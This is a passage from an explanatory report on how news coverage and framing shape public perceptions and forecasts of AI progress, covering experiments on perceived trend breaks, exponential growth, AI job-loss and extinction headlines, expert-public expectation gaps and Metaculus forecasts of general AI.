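| 4 | 28.4°F | Froze | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 28.8°F | Froze | 20% | 66% |
| 6 | 29.2°F | Did not freeze | 18% | 11% |
| 7 | 29.6°F | Did not freeze | 12% | 4% |
| 8 | 30.0°F | Did not freeze | 7% | 2% |
| 9 | 30.4°F | Did not freeze | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 30.8°F | Did not freeze | – | – |

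Nothing special happened between the fifth and sixth winters, but the model is fairly confident that something did when given the lake record. It is unsure when given the temperatures, because the assumed variance is large enough to account for much of the rise. With a variance 2.6 times smaller, the 20% figure would become 34%. Liu and colleagues made the same adjustment to their own model and also found that it placed breaks in the temperature data more confidently. Across their 30 pairs of simulated records, the probabilities were more concentrated for lakes than for temperatures.

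Anyone reading the temperature column would see a steady rise at once, but the model cannot detect one because it assumes a single break and estimates only where it falls. It can therefore explain why people agree on the date of an imaginary break, but not why they believe in one when a gradual trend would fit better. To tell whether a break is real, a forecaster has to compare how well the data fit with and without one, as statistical tests for structural change do.

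### Gradual change and "firsts"

News about AI often reports that a system has done something for the first time. Suppose that AI systems improve by two points on an exam with every release, and newspapers report only the first release that passes. Readers will see a sudden change in ability, although every release improved by the same amount. The date of the apparent break also depends on the threshold. If the lake in the example needed temperatures below 28°F to freeze, the break would appear after the second winter instead of the fifth.

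Yes-or-no reports can also hide change. The lake froze in each of the first five winters while the temperature rose by 1.6°F. News coverage that reports only whether AI has passed an exam may likewise hide years of progress towards the pass mark and any improvement afterwards.

A perceived break could make forecasts too low as well as too high. Someone who thinks the town jumped to a new, stable climate would expect the twentieth winter to be about 30.0°F, the average of the last five. Someone who sees a steady trend would expect 34.8°F. The first person may be more alarmed about the warming so far but expect less of it in the future. Liu and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts, so we can't tell from their results whether the illusion raises or lowers them.

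The researchers present their findings as an explanation of the "boiling frog" effect, in which people fail to react to danger that grows slowly. Real frogs jump out when the water gets dangerously hot, as Grist notes, but the effect is better supported in people. Earlier research found that people judge what weather is normal by the past two to eight years, so their idea of normal shifts as the climate changes. Liu and colleagues also cite a Florida survey in which many people could not detect five-year rises in temperature, and beliefs and party affiliation influenced perceptions of risk more than the temperatures did.

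The lake experiment is weaker evidence for this effect because participants saw 80 years of data at once. People who live through a change, or follow it in the news, see it a little at a time and may forget where it started. The temperature group also rated the town's change at 6.6 out of 10, so they were not indifferent to it. The experiment suggests that news reports of gradual AI progress can make the trend seem less important, but not that readers will miss it.

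*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account on Springer Nature Communities, advises journalists to highlight clear shifts such as the disappearance of white Christmases. Rachit Dubey, a co-author, told Grist that this does not mislead people, since both graphs show the same trend. The graphs do show the same trend, but if the proposed mechanism is right, the advice works partly by giving people a false belief about how suddenly things changed. That false belief matters more to a forecaster than to someone deciding whether to care about the climate.

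Dubey also said the study explains why "climate stripes", which show each year's temperature as a blue or red band, are popular. *Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that unlabelled stripes did not make people perceive more risk or estimate past warming more accurately. People who saw them were less willing to take action than people who saw no graph. This shows that a striking format can fail to change beliefs, but it does not refute the lake study, because stripes use many shades and were not compared with a temperature graph.

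The known replications of the lake study come from the original team, and other influential findings about climate communication have held up poorly when new researchers tested them. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence, in five replication studies with 3,216 participants, that three highly cited strategies persuade people.

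### Growth that speeds up

The Townsville data changed at a constant rate. People find it harder to judge exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage each period and so by ever larger amounts. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020, when the epidemic dominated the news. The average estimates formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

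Rewording the question can remove much of the error. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease. They described the same growth in two ways and asked either how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million.

| Growth described as | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
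|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Using a threshold helped people here, although thresholds can mislead people about the shape of past change. Going from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings, or 30 days, which a person can count without imagining a huge number. People might likewise do better at forecasting when AI will reach a given level than how capable it will be in a given year. But participants in this experiment didn't have to judge whether the growth would continue, which is usually the hardest part of forecasting AI.

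The way a graph is drawn can make the error larger or smaller. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. People underestimated most when the vertical axis was linear and extended far enough to fit a more advanced outbreak, which made the early growth look flat. They did better with a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal percentage changes and exponential growth looks like a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested 521 people and also found that logarithmic axes helped. Their participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth, and those who knew more mathematics made smaller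 errors.

Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that the field's classic experiment, published in the 1970s, was flawed and that scientists cite it too readily. The coronavirus studies collected their own data, so the case for the bias no longer depends on that experiment.

The finding closest to incremental news coverage is about how often people receive updates. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students series of numbers that described processes such as pollution. Some students saw three numbers, such as 3, 20 and 148. Others saw the same growth in five or seven numbers, such as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. All had 20 seconds to predict a later value, which for this series was about 8,100 if the growth continued.

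Students who saw seven numbers gave predictions about a third as large as those who saw three. In Wagenaar and Timmers' fitted model, students multiplied the last number by roughly 7.6 after three numbers, 2.2 after five and 1.9 after seven, almost regardless of how fast the series grew. The correct multiplier for the slowest series was about 55. More numbers meant smaller steps between them and apparently made students less willing to give a large answer.

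If newspaper readers react similarly, frequent reports of small advances could lead them to expect less progress than a few reports of large ones, even if every report is accurate. A professional who fits a curve to the data should be less affected than a student guessing in 20 seconds.

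## Experiments that told readers AI was near, dangerous or beneficial

The lake experiment varied how a trend looked. In other experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to read different texts about AI and questioned them straight afterwards. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers are much better evidence of an effect on readers than counts of how often newspapers use each frame.

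The participants were lay readers, mostly American adults who answer online surveys. The researchers did not test forecasters or officials, who may know more about AI and have other sources of information. The texts changed lay readers' opinions of AI more easily than their predictions of when it would take jobs.

### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts thought advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave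 their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of these policies. The three forecast groups combined were more concerned than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. The university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the rise in concern as modest and adds that people who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, though not by a meaningful amount.

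The press release is inconsistent about worry. It says people who read shorter timelines were slightly more anxious about their jobs, but also that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The abstract fits the second statement better.

If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two groups had to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a small effect of the date, but probably not one as large as the 0.40 standard deviations in the lake study.

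The 2060 forecast made people more worried about losing their jobs within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the 2026 date hard to believe. This could explain why the 2026 forecast had little effect, but not why a forecast of job losses 36 years away would make anyone more worried about the next ten. Perhaps people reacted to the list of threatened professions and paid little attention to the year. The control group read no such list, so concern may have risen only because reading about automation made people think about losing their jobs.

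### Headlines about human extinction

Some critics argue that warnings about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom.

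Participants in each treatment group read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another's were about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across the treatment groups.

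The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, in points. A dash means the researchers did not use that question in that experiment.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
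| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted their results because, with so many tests, some would look significant by chance. After the adjustment, only the two effects on existential risks and the +0.18 effect were clearly significant. The existential headlines therefore made AI seem more capable of catastrophe but did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

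The best evidence of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large distraction effect on this rating is unlikely. But critics also worry about journalists and legislators, who have limited time. If a parliamentary committee spends a morning on extinction, it has less time for biased hiring software. Survey ratings don't capture this tradeoff, because a participant can rate both dangers highly.

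These results provide little evidence about timelines. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, and they later realised that this mixed likelihood with impact. The question about the next ten years is the closest to a forecasting question, but their main results for it concern immediate harms. Someone could read the headlines and believe that AI might one day destroy humanity without expecting that to happen any sooner.

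### Social progress and Pandora's box

Researchers have also tested two common frames for new technology. The "social progress" frame presents it as a way to solve problems and improve lives, and the "Pandora's box" frame presents it as a danger people may be unable to control.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested hopeful and frightening messages about AI on 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence suggesting that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, others read one suggesting that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, and others read both. Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences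 was statistically significant, and it was small.

Pictures alone had no clear effect, but they mattered when combined with the sentences. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Alexa and Siri to 2.22 among those who saw the frightening sentence with images of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. A study that codes only the text of news articles may therefore miss part of how a newspaper frames AI.

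Longer texts had larger effects in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, such as health care and education. Participants then rated AI's future effects from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). Compared with a control group that read only a definition of AI, readers of the positive article rated these effects 0.40 points higher, and readers of the negative article rated them 0.80 points lower. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one did not significantly reduce it.

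Support for developing AI rose by 0.24 points after the positive article and fell by 0.67 after the negative one. The researchers report the same two figures for a separate question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

The comparison with the control group also has a weakness, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, while the positive and negative groups had 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers lost more than a third of the people they assigned to read an article, and those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. Comparing the two article groups largely avoids this problem. Their ratings of AI's effects differed by 1.2 points, a large gap on a seven-point scale.

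### Following the news for six months

Reading one text in a survey is very different from following the news for months. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) re-interviewed 1,205 of Bingaman and colleagues' participants in September and October 2020. People who had followed technology news almost daily in March became more supportive of AI than those who had rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Earlier attitudes mattered more. Among otherwise similar people, those who had been one point more supportive in March were still about half a point more supportive in the autumn.

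These people chose how much news to follow, so the link may not be causal. People who already like technology are more likely to read about it. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for earlier attitudes, but their three questions measured those attitudes imperfectly, so earlier enthusiasm may still explain part of the link. The link also did not appear among people who seldom watched science fiction or talked about technology.

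The same survey suggests that readers do not simply absorb the balance of the coverage. The social progress frame appeared in 55% of the AI coverage from that period and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. But when asked what first came to mind about AI, only 9% of respondents gave an answer that fitted social progress and 13% one that fitted Pandora's box. Another 11% mentioned science fiction. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention either frame.

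### Why opinions move more easily than dates

People often answer opinion questions from whatever comes to mind, which an article's framing can influence. Someone who has just read about AI diagnosing diseases can readily say whether they support AI. But to estimate when AI will take most jobs, they need some idea of how fast the technology is improving and how quickly employers will adopt it, and an article that gives only a predicted year doesn't help with either.

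Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) argue in *When Will AI Transform Society?* that judging *when* something will happen depends more on knowledge than judging *whether* it will happen. They asked 1,026 Swedes about six possible developments, including medical breakthroughs, mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence. Most people can form a view on whether AI will improve medicine, and 82.6% of the Swedes expected it to bring medical breakthroughs.

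Averages can also hide changes in expected dates. A frightening article pushes nearly everyone in one direction, but a forecast of 2060 should make some people expect automation sooner and others later. Suppose half of a group expects it in 2040 and the other half in 2080, and everyone moves a quarter of the way towards 2060. The two halves now expect 2045 and 2075, but the average is still 2060.

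The mock articles may also have changed answers more easily because they discussed AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the questions that followed covered the same subjects. Participants could have repeated what they had just read without changing their minds for long, and the published results cover only answers given right after reading.

The contrast between opinions and dates comes from comparing separate experiments, which used different texts and questions. No known experiment has varied both the tone of an article and the date in it. None has described the same new model as an incremental advance to some readers and a breakthrough to others, then asked both groups for a timeline.

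### Weak texts, doubtful forecasts or firm beliefs

The texts may have been too weak, as Bingaman and colleagues suggest about their own single sentences. The other experiments support this explanation, because longer texts clearly had larger effects, although the experiments also differ in other ways. Compared with the control group, the frightening sentence lowered support for AI by about 2% of the length of the scale, which could be chance. The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability for catastrophe by 6% to 7%, and the negative mock article moved opinions by 11% to 13%.

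Length explains Menon and Zhang's results less well, because their 2026 and 2060 forecasts had similar texts and the 2060 one caused more worry. A longer article that gave reasons for an early date might still have changed expectations. Real news also mixes hopeful and frightening messages. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, support among participants who read both sentences did not differ significantly from that in any other group.

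Disbelief could plausibly explain the weak effect of the 2026 date, as Menon and Zhang suggest, but they did not test how a forecast's credibility affected people's reactions. Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies' decisions, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, but the experiment's texts cited experts, whom readers may trust more. An experiment could test this by attributing the same date to a company's chief executive for some readers and to an independent economist for others.

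Sceptics of the 2026 date had a point, since US unemployment was still 4.2% in October 2026, according to *Anthropic 内部调查* from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). Readers who ignore a forecast in an experiment aren't necessarily bad at forecasting, because the forecast may be a poor one.

Firm prior beliefs are hard to distinguish from disbelief in a forecast, because someone who expects automation in 2050 will find a forecast of 2026 unbelievable for that reason. Opinions in Brewer and colleagues' survey were stable, which suggests that some beliefs are firm. But the mock articles changed opinions considerably, so people's general views of AI cannot be very firm, even if their beliefs about dates are.

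People also hold on to views out of political loyalty, but this has been less true of AI than of many subjects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. There is still a partisan gap in the United States. In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast", as did 64% of adults overall.

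Many people now also fear for jobs without any prompting from researchers. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job loss from AI. If someone repeated Menon and Zhang's experiment today, many participants would already have this fear, so even a believable text might not worry them much more.

### Agreement about today's AI, disagreement about 2030

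People can also agree about what AI does now and still expect very different futures. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff. In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The table also draws on IT Home and on TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

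| Belief | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will carry out a study on its own by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers only) |
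| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The public and staff seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff. Even so, the public expects growth of 5.4%, more than twice the previous year's 2.2%.

People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Much of the groups' disagreement about the economy may therefore come from their disagreement about AI's abilities.

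Inside knowledge could explain the gap even if the groups agree about present abilities, contrary to what TecnoAndroid argues. Staff often try models before their release, so they may have seen faster improvement than the public has. They also get more out of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other Americans said a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less.

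Outside the company too, people who use AI tend to expect more of it. Of Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% thought it would manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Among Anthropic's staff, 96% thought so, far more than even the regular users. People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join an AI company, and colleagues may reinforce one another's views. Staff also have a financial interest in optimism, since the company's value depends partly on what people expect of future AI.

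The survey did not measure what either group read, so it cannot show that news coverage caused the gap. It does suggest that articles comparing a new model with those of one and two years earlier might narrow the gap, because the groups disagree about how fast models are improving. Articles that only describe accurately what a new model can do seem less likely to narrow it, because the groups already largely agree on that.

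The public's expectations also change. When Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a five-point rise in samples this large. People may have been reacting to news about AI, but the two surveys reached different people, and the published figures do not link respondents' answers to what they had read.

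## The Gato release and the Metaculus forecast of general AI

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy, has collected predictions about general AI since 2020. Researchers can use these to study how forecasts respond to events over months or years, which they cannot do with experiments that question readers once. The median predicted date moved sharply earlier in the spring of 2022, around the time the AI laboratory DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm.

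A drop like that could be an overreaction to exciting news or a sensible response to evidence. To tell which, we first need to know what people were predicting.

### Four tasks for one system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the question to Metaculus users in January 2020. An early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had a grander title but required only that one system do four things a typical college-educated person can do:

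- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles such as working out what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
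- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", so a developer cannot just bundle four programs together. For example, the system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. Forecasters predict the date when someone first publicly describes a system that meets the criteria.

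Completing the question's four tasks would fall far short of transformative AI. A system could do so and still be unable to do most jobs, while one that can do most jobs might never have learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. A headline saying that forecasters expect "AGI" in 2027 would match the question's original title but mislead readers about what the forecasters predicted.

### How the newest forecasts dominate

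Metaculus participants spread probability over the possible dates without placing bets, and can change their forecasts at any time. The "community prediction" is a weighted median of each person's latest forecast. Metaculus numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. The community prediction excludes bots by default, even though an AI won the site's seasonal tournament in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

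The weighting strongly favors recent forecasts. When the question had 354 forecasters, in spring 2022, the newest 24 forecasts would have held about half the total weight. Old forecasts lose influence but rarely drop out. By default, they lapse after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is 18 years for this question because it is due to close in 2200.

News can therefore move the community prediction without changing anyone's mind. In about a month that spring, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354. If the 70 newcomers had also made the 70 latest forecasts, they would have held seven-eighths of the weight. Their real share was smaller because existing forecasters were updating too. But if the news attracted people who already expected AI soon, they could have moved the median by years. At least one observer suspected at the time that new papers and alarmed blog posts had done this.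 Researchers could check this with the individual forecasting histories, but not with the published median alone.

Forecasters also see news on the site, where software matches stories to questions. In late October 2025, the stories beside this question included one from The Verge about OpenAI's "AGI problem" and one from TechCrunch about a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### From 2032 to 2047 and back

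| When people forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Spring 2022, before Gato | 2043, then 2039, then 2036 |
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 |
| By February 2025 | October 2027 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 |

The median forecast had already fallen by seven years in spring 2022 when DeepMind presented Gato that May, and it fell again afterward. Google had published PaLM, a large language model, in April, and other striking papers appeared in the same weeks. Labelling the whole drop "Gato" on a chart would attribute to one release a change that followed several.

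Chris_Leong (2023) noted in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that by March 2023 the median was little more than two years away. Commenters on that post graphed the forecasts for a harder Metaculus question about general AI, which had drifted later during 2021 and then dropped steeply. One fitted a straight line to the data and extrapolated to when the predicted date would equal the current date, which gave October 2025. Starting the line in 2022 gave 31 October 2023. Another commenter saw a single steep drop in early 2022 with little change afterwards, and thought the data were too noisy to tell which month it happened. Both extrapolated dates have passed, and in July 2026 the median for the harder question was November 2030, according to Metaculus.

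### One forecaster's reason for moving to 2026

In an online discussion, a forecaster on the weakly general AI question explained why the news of Gato had moved their prediction from 2034 to 2026. The community's median was 2042 when they predicted 2034. They had mainly doubted whether anyone would try to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. If researchers never found that combination exciting, the question would resolve long after the tasks became feasible. Gato removed much of this doubt because it combined both kinds of task.

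Gato did not meet the Metaculus question's criteria, and its conversation was often superficial or wrong, but it showed that a leading laboratory was interested in building the kind of system the question described. That reason to change the forecast depends on the question's wording. It would have been just as good if no newspaper had mentioned Gato, and much weaker for a question about jobs or economic growth.

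This is only one person's account, and other people may well have reacted to excited articles. The forecaster also admitted to deferring somewhat to the community. If many participants do that, a fall in the median will cause further falls, so the same news will count more than once.

Doubt about whether anyone would run the required tests may also explain why the median stopped falling. Between March 2023 and February 2025 it moved about two years later, although AI was improving quickly. Developers had little commercial reason to test a model on *Montezuma's Revenge* or in a prize-style Turing test, so forecasters may have expected a delay between building a capable system and demonstrating it. If the July 2026 median is about right, the earlier forecast of 2026 was about a year too early, and the forecasts of 2034 and 2042 were about seven and fifteen years too late. On that evidence,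 the drop in the median after Gato was reasonable, at least for this narrow target.

### Measuring overreaction

Judging a forecast revision by the eventual outcome can take years, and luck affects the result. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposes a test that requires no knowledge of the news or of the correct response to it. The idea is that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

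Let p be the forecaster's probability that an event will happen. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in p. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster who starts at p₀ and ends at p_T,

E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)],

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

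For a single revision from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's next probability must on average equal the current one, because anyone who expects to be at 30% tomorrow should be at 30% today. The average of p − q is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression. Forecasters who overreact tend to move back towards 50% afterwards, which makes the average positive.

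Movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. By February 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of weakly general AI before 25 December 2025 at 25%. The question was still open in July 2026, so that probability went to zero. If it fell in one step, movement was 0.0625 and uncertainty fell by 0.1875, three times as much. A rational forecaster starting at 25% would see movement fall short like this in three cases out of four. In the fourth, the probability would jump to 100% and movement would be 0.5625. Average movement over the four cases is 0.1875, the same as the fall in uncertainty.

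Now suppose someone's probability that AI will reach some level by 2030 goes from 20% to 35%, back to 25% and up to 40%.

| Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.16 |
| 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 25% | 0.0100 | 0.1875 |
| 40% | 0.0225 | 0.24 |

Movement is 0.055, and uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24. The forecaster has changed direction twice. A perfectly rational person could follow the same path if the evidence happened to point one way and then the other, even though it looks like overreaction to headlines.

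Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much a single path must move before it counts as evidence of irrational forecasting. By their formula, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% and continues until the answer is known will exceed a total movement of about 2.2 at most 5% of the time. Reaching 2.2 would take 97 swings of 15 percentage points. A path that hardly moves doesn't prove irrationality either, because some kinds of evidence arrive in tiny, steady steps. In practice, the test pools many paths, and their rule of thumb is a combined movement of at least 3, which would take 55 paths like the one in the table.

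Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 people made forecasts about nearly 300 geopolitical events. Taken together, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal.

### Why median years will not do

We can't apply the same test to the median dates from 2020 to 2026 alone, which swung by decades. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which gives their movements a natural scale, but years have no such limits. A six-year revision is large for a forecaster who was confident of 2042 but small for one who thought any year this century possible. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of *expected* values, however jumpy, could be the likely result of rational updating unless we also know how uncertain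 the forecaster was. If we know that, we can compare the squared movements with the fall in variance.

A median is worse still, because even a rational forecaster's median can move predictably. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2080, and will learn the answer tomorrow. Today's median is 2030, but tomorrow's will be either 2030 or 2080, with an expected value of 2050.

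A median forecast also moves later as time passes without the event happening. In February 2025, the Metaculus forecast had a median of October 2027 and an upper quartile of March 2032. Anyone who held those beliefs and learned only that nothing had arrived by the end of 2025 should have moved the median to between those two dates. The actual median in July 2026 was September 2027. Although the median had barely moved, the forecast had therefore shifted towards faster progress, either because forecasters had seen encouraging evidence or because different people were forecasting.

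Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a fixed date and tracking the probability that general AI arrives before it. They should also track the same people throughout, because the identity describes one person's beliefs, and a crowd's forecast can change just because its members do.

### The test applied to AI questions

Only one known study has applied the test to AI forecasts. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, analysed thousands of Metaculus questions, 199 of them in the site's artificial intelligence category, and could not reject the hypothesis of rational updating. For the AI questions, average movement was 0.0219, which exceeded the average fall in uncertainty of 0.0144 by 52%. Across all questions, the excess was 25%.

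These figures suggest overreaction, but the study cannot establish it. Grilo tested each question separately and averaged the results, which makes a small, consistent excess hard to detect. The 199 questions had a combined movement of about 4.4, enough for a pooled test under Augenblick and Rabin's rule. But the sample mixed probabilities with dates and quantities, which Grilo rescaled by dividing each expected value by the width of the range Metaculus allowed, so their movement depends on that width. On a question that allows dates from 2020 to 2200, a six-year revision adds 0.001 to movement. If the range ended in 2100, the same revision would add five times as much. Grilo also excluded the first half of each question's life, on the grounds that early predictions are less reliable.

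Among 33 AI questions with known answers, those with more excess movement had less accurate forecasts. Overreaction would produce this pattern, but so would surprising events, which cause large revisions and make a question hard to predict.

### Measuring underreaction

The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko devised a test that works from the opposite direction, by asking whether a revision predicts the error that remains after it:

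outcome − new forecast = α + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise.

If forecasters use new information fully, β is zero. Suppose they raise their average prediction of an AI system's exam score from 50 to 60, and the system then scores 65. If this happens regularly, β is 0.5, and their revisions are only two-thirds as large as they should be. A negative β means they revise too much.

A positive β for a group's average does not show that any member is irrational. Each person may respond correctly to what they have read, while the average lags because nobody has read everything. On Metaculus, the average can also lag because some people have not logged in since the news broke. In spring 2022 the forecast fell from 2043 to 2039 and then to 2036. This could be slow adjustment of this kind, or each fall could be a response to a new paper.

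The test requires known outcomes, so nobody can apply it to the general AI questions until they resolve. Researchers could apply it to resolved questions about AI benchmarks, but no known study has done so.

The same people can overreact to some news and underreact to other news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they will move too far on routine product news and not far enough on a real breakthrough. Pooling the two kinds of news in one test could then hide both errors, so researchers would have to grade how informative each event was before looking at how the forecasts moved.

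## DeepSeek in January 2025: a release reported as a turning point

On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models came close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Headlines described a crisis for the American industry. The cost figure had been published a month earlier and covered much less than most of the comparisons implied.

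### From the paper to the sell-off

DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, in late December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the training cost at $5.576 million and reported performance comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialists noticed immediately. On 26 December the programmer Simon Willison called the training cost by far the most interesting detail.

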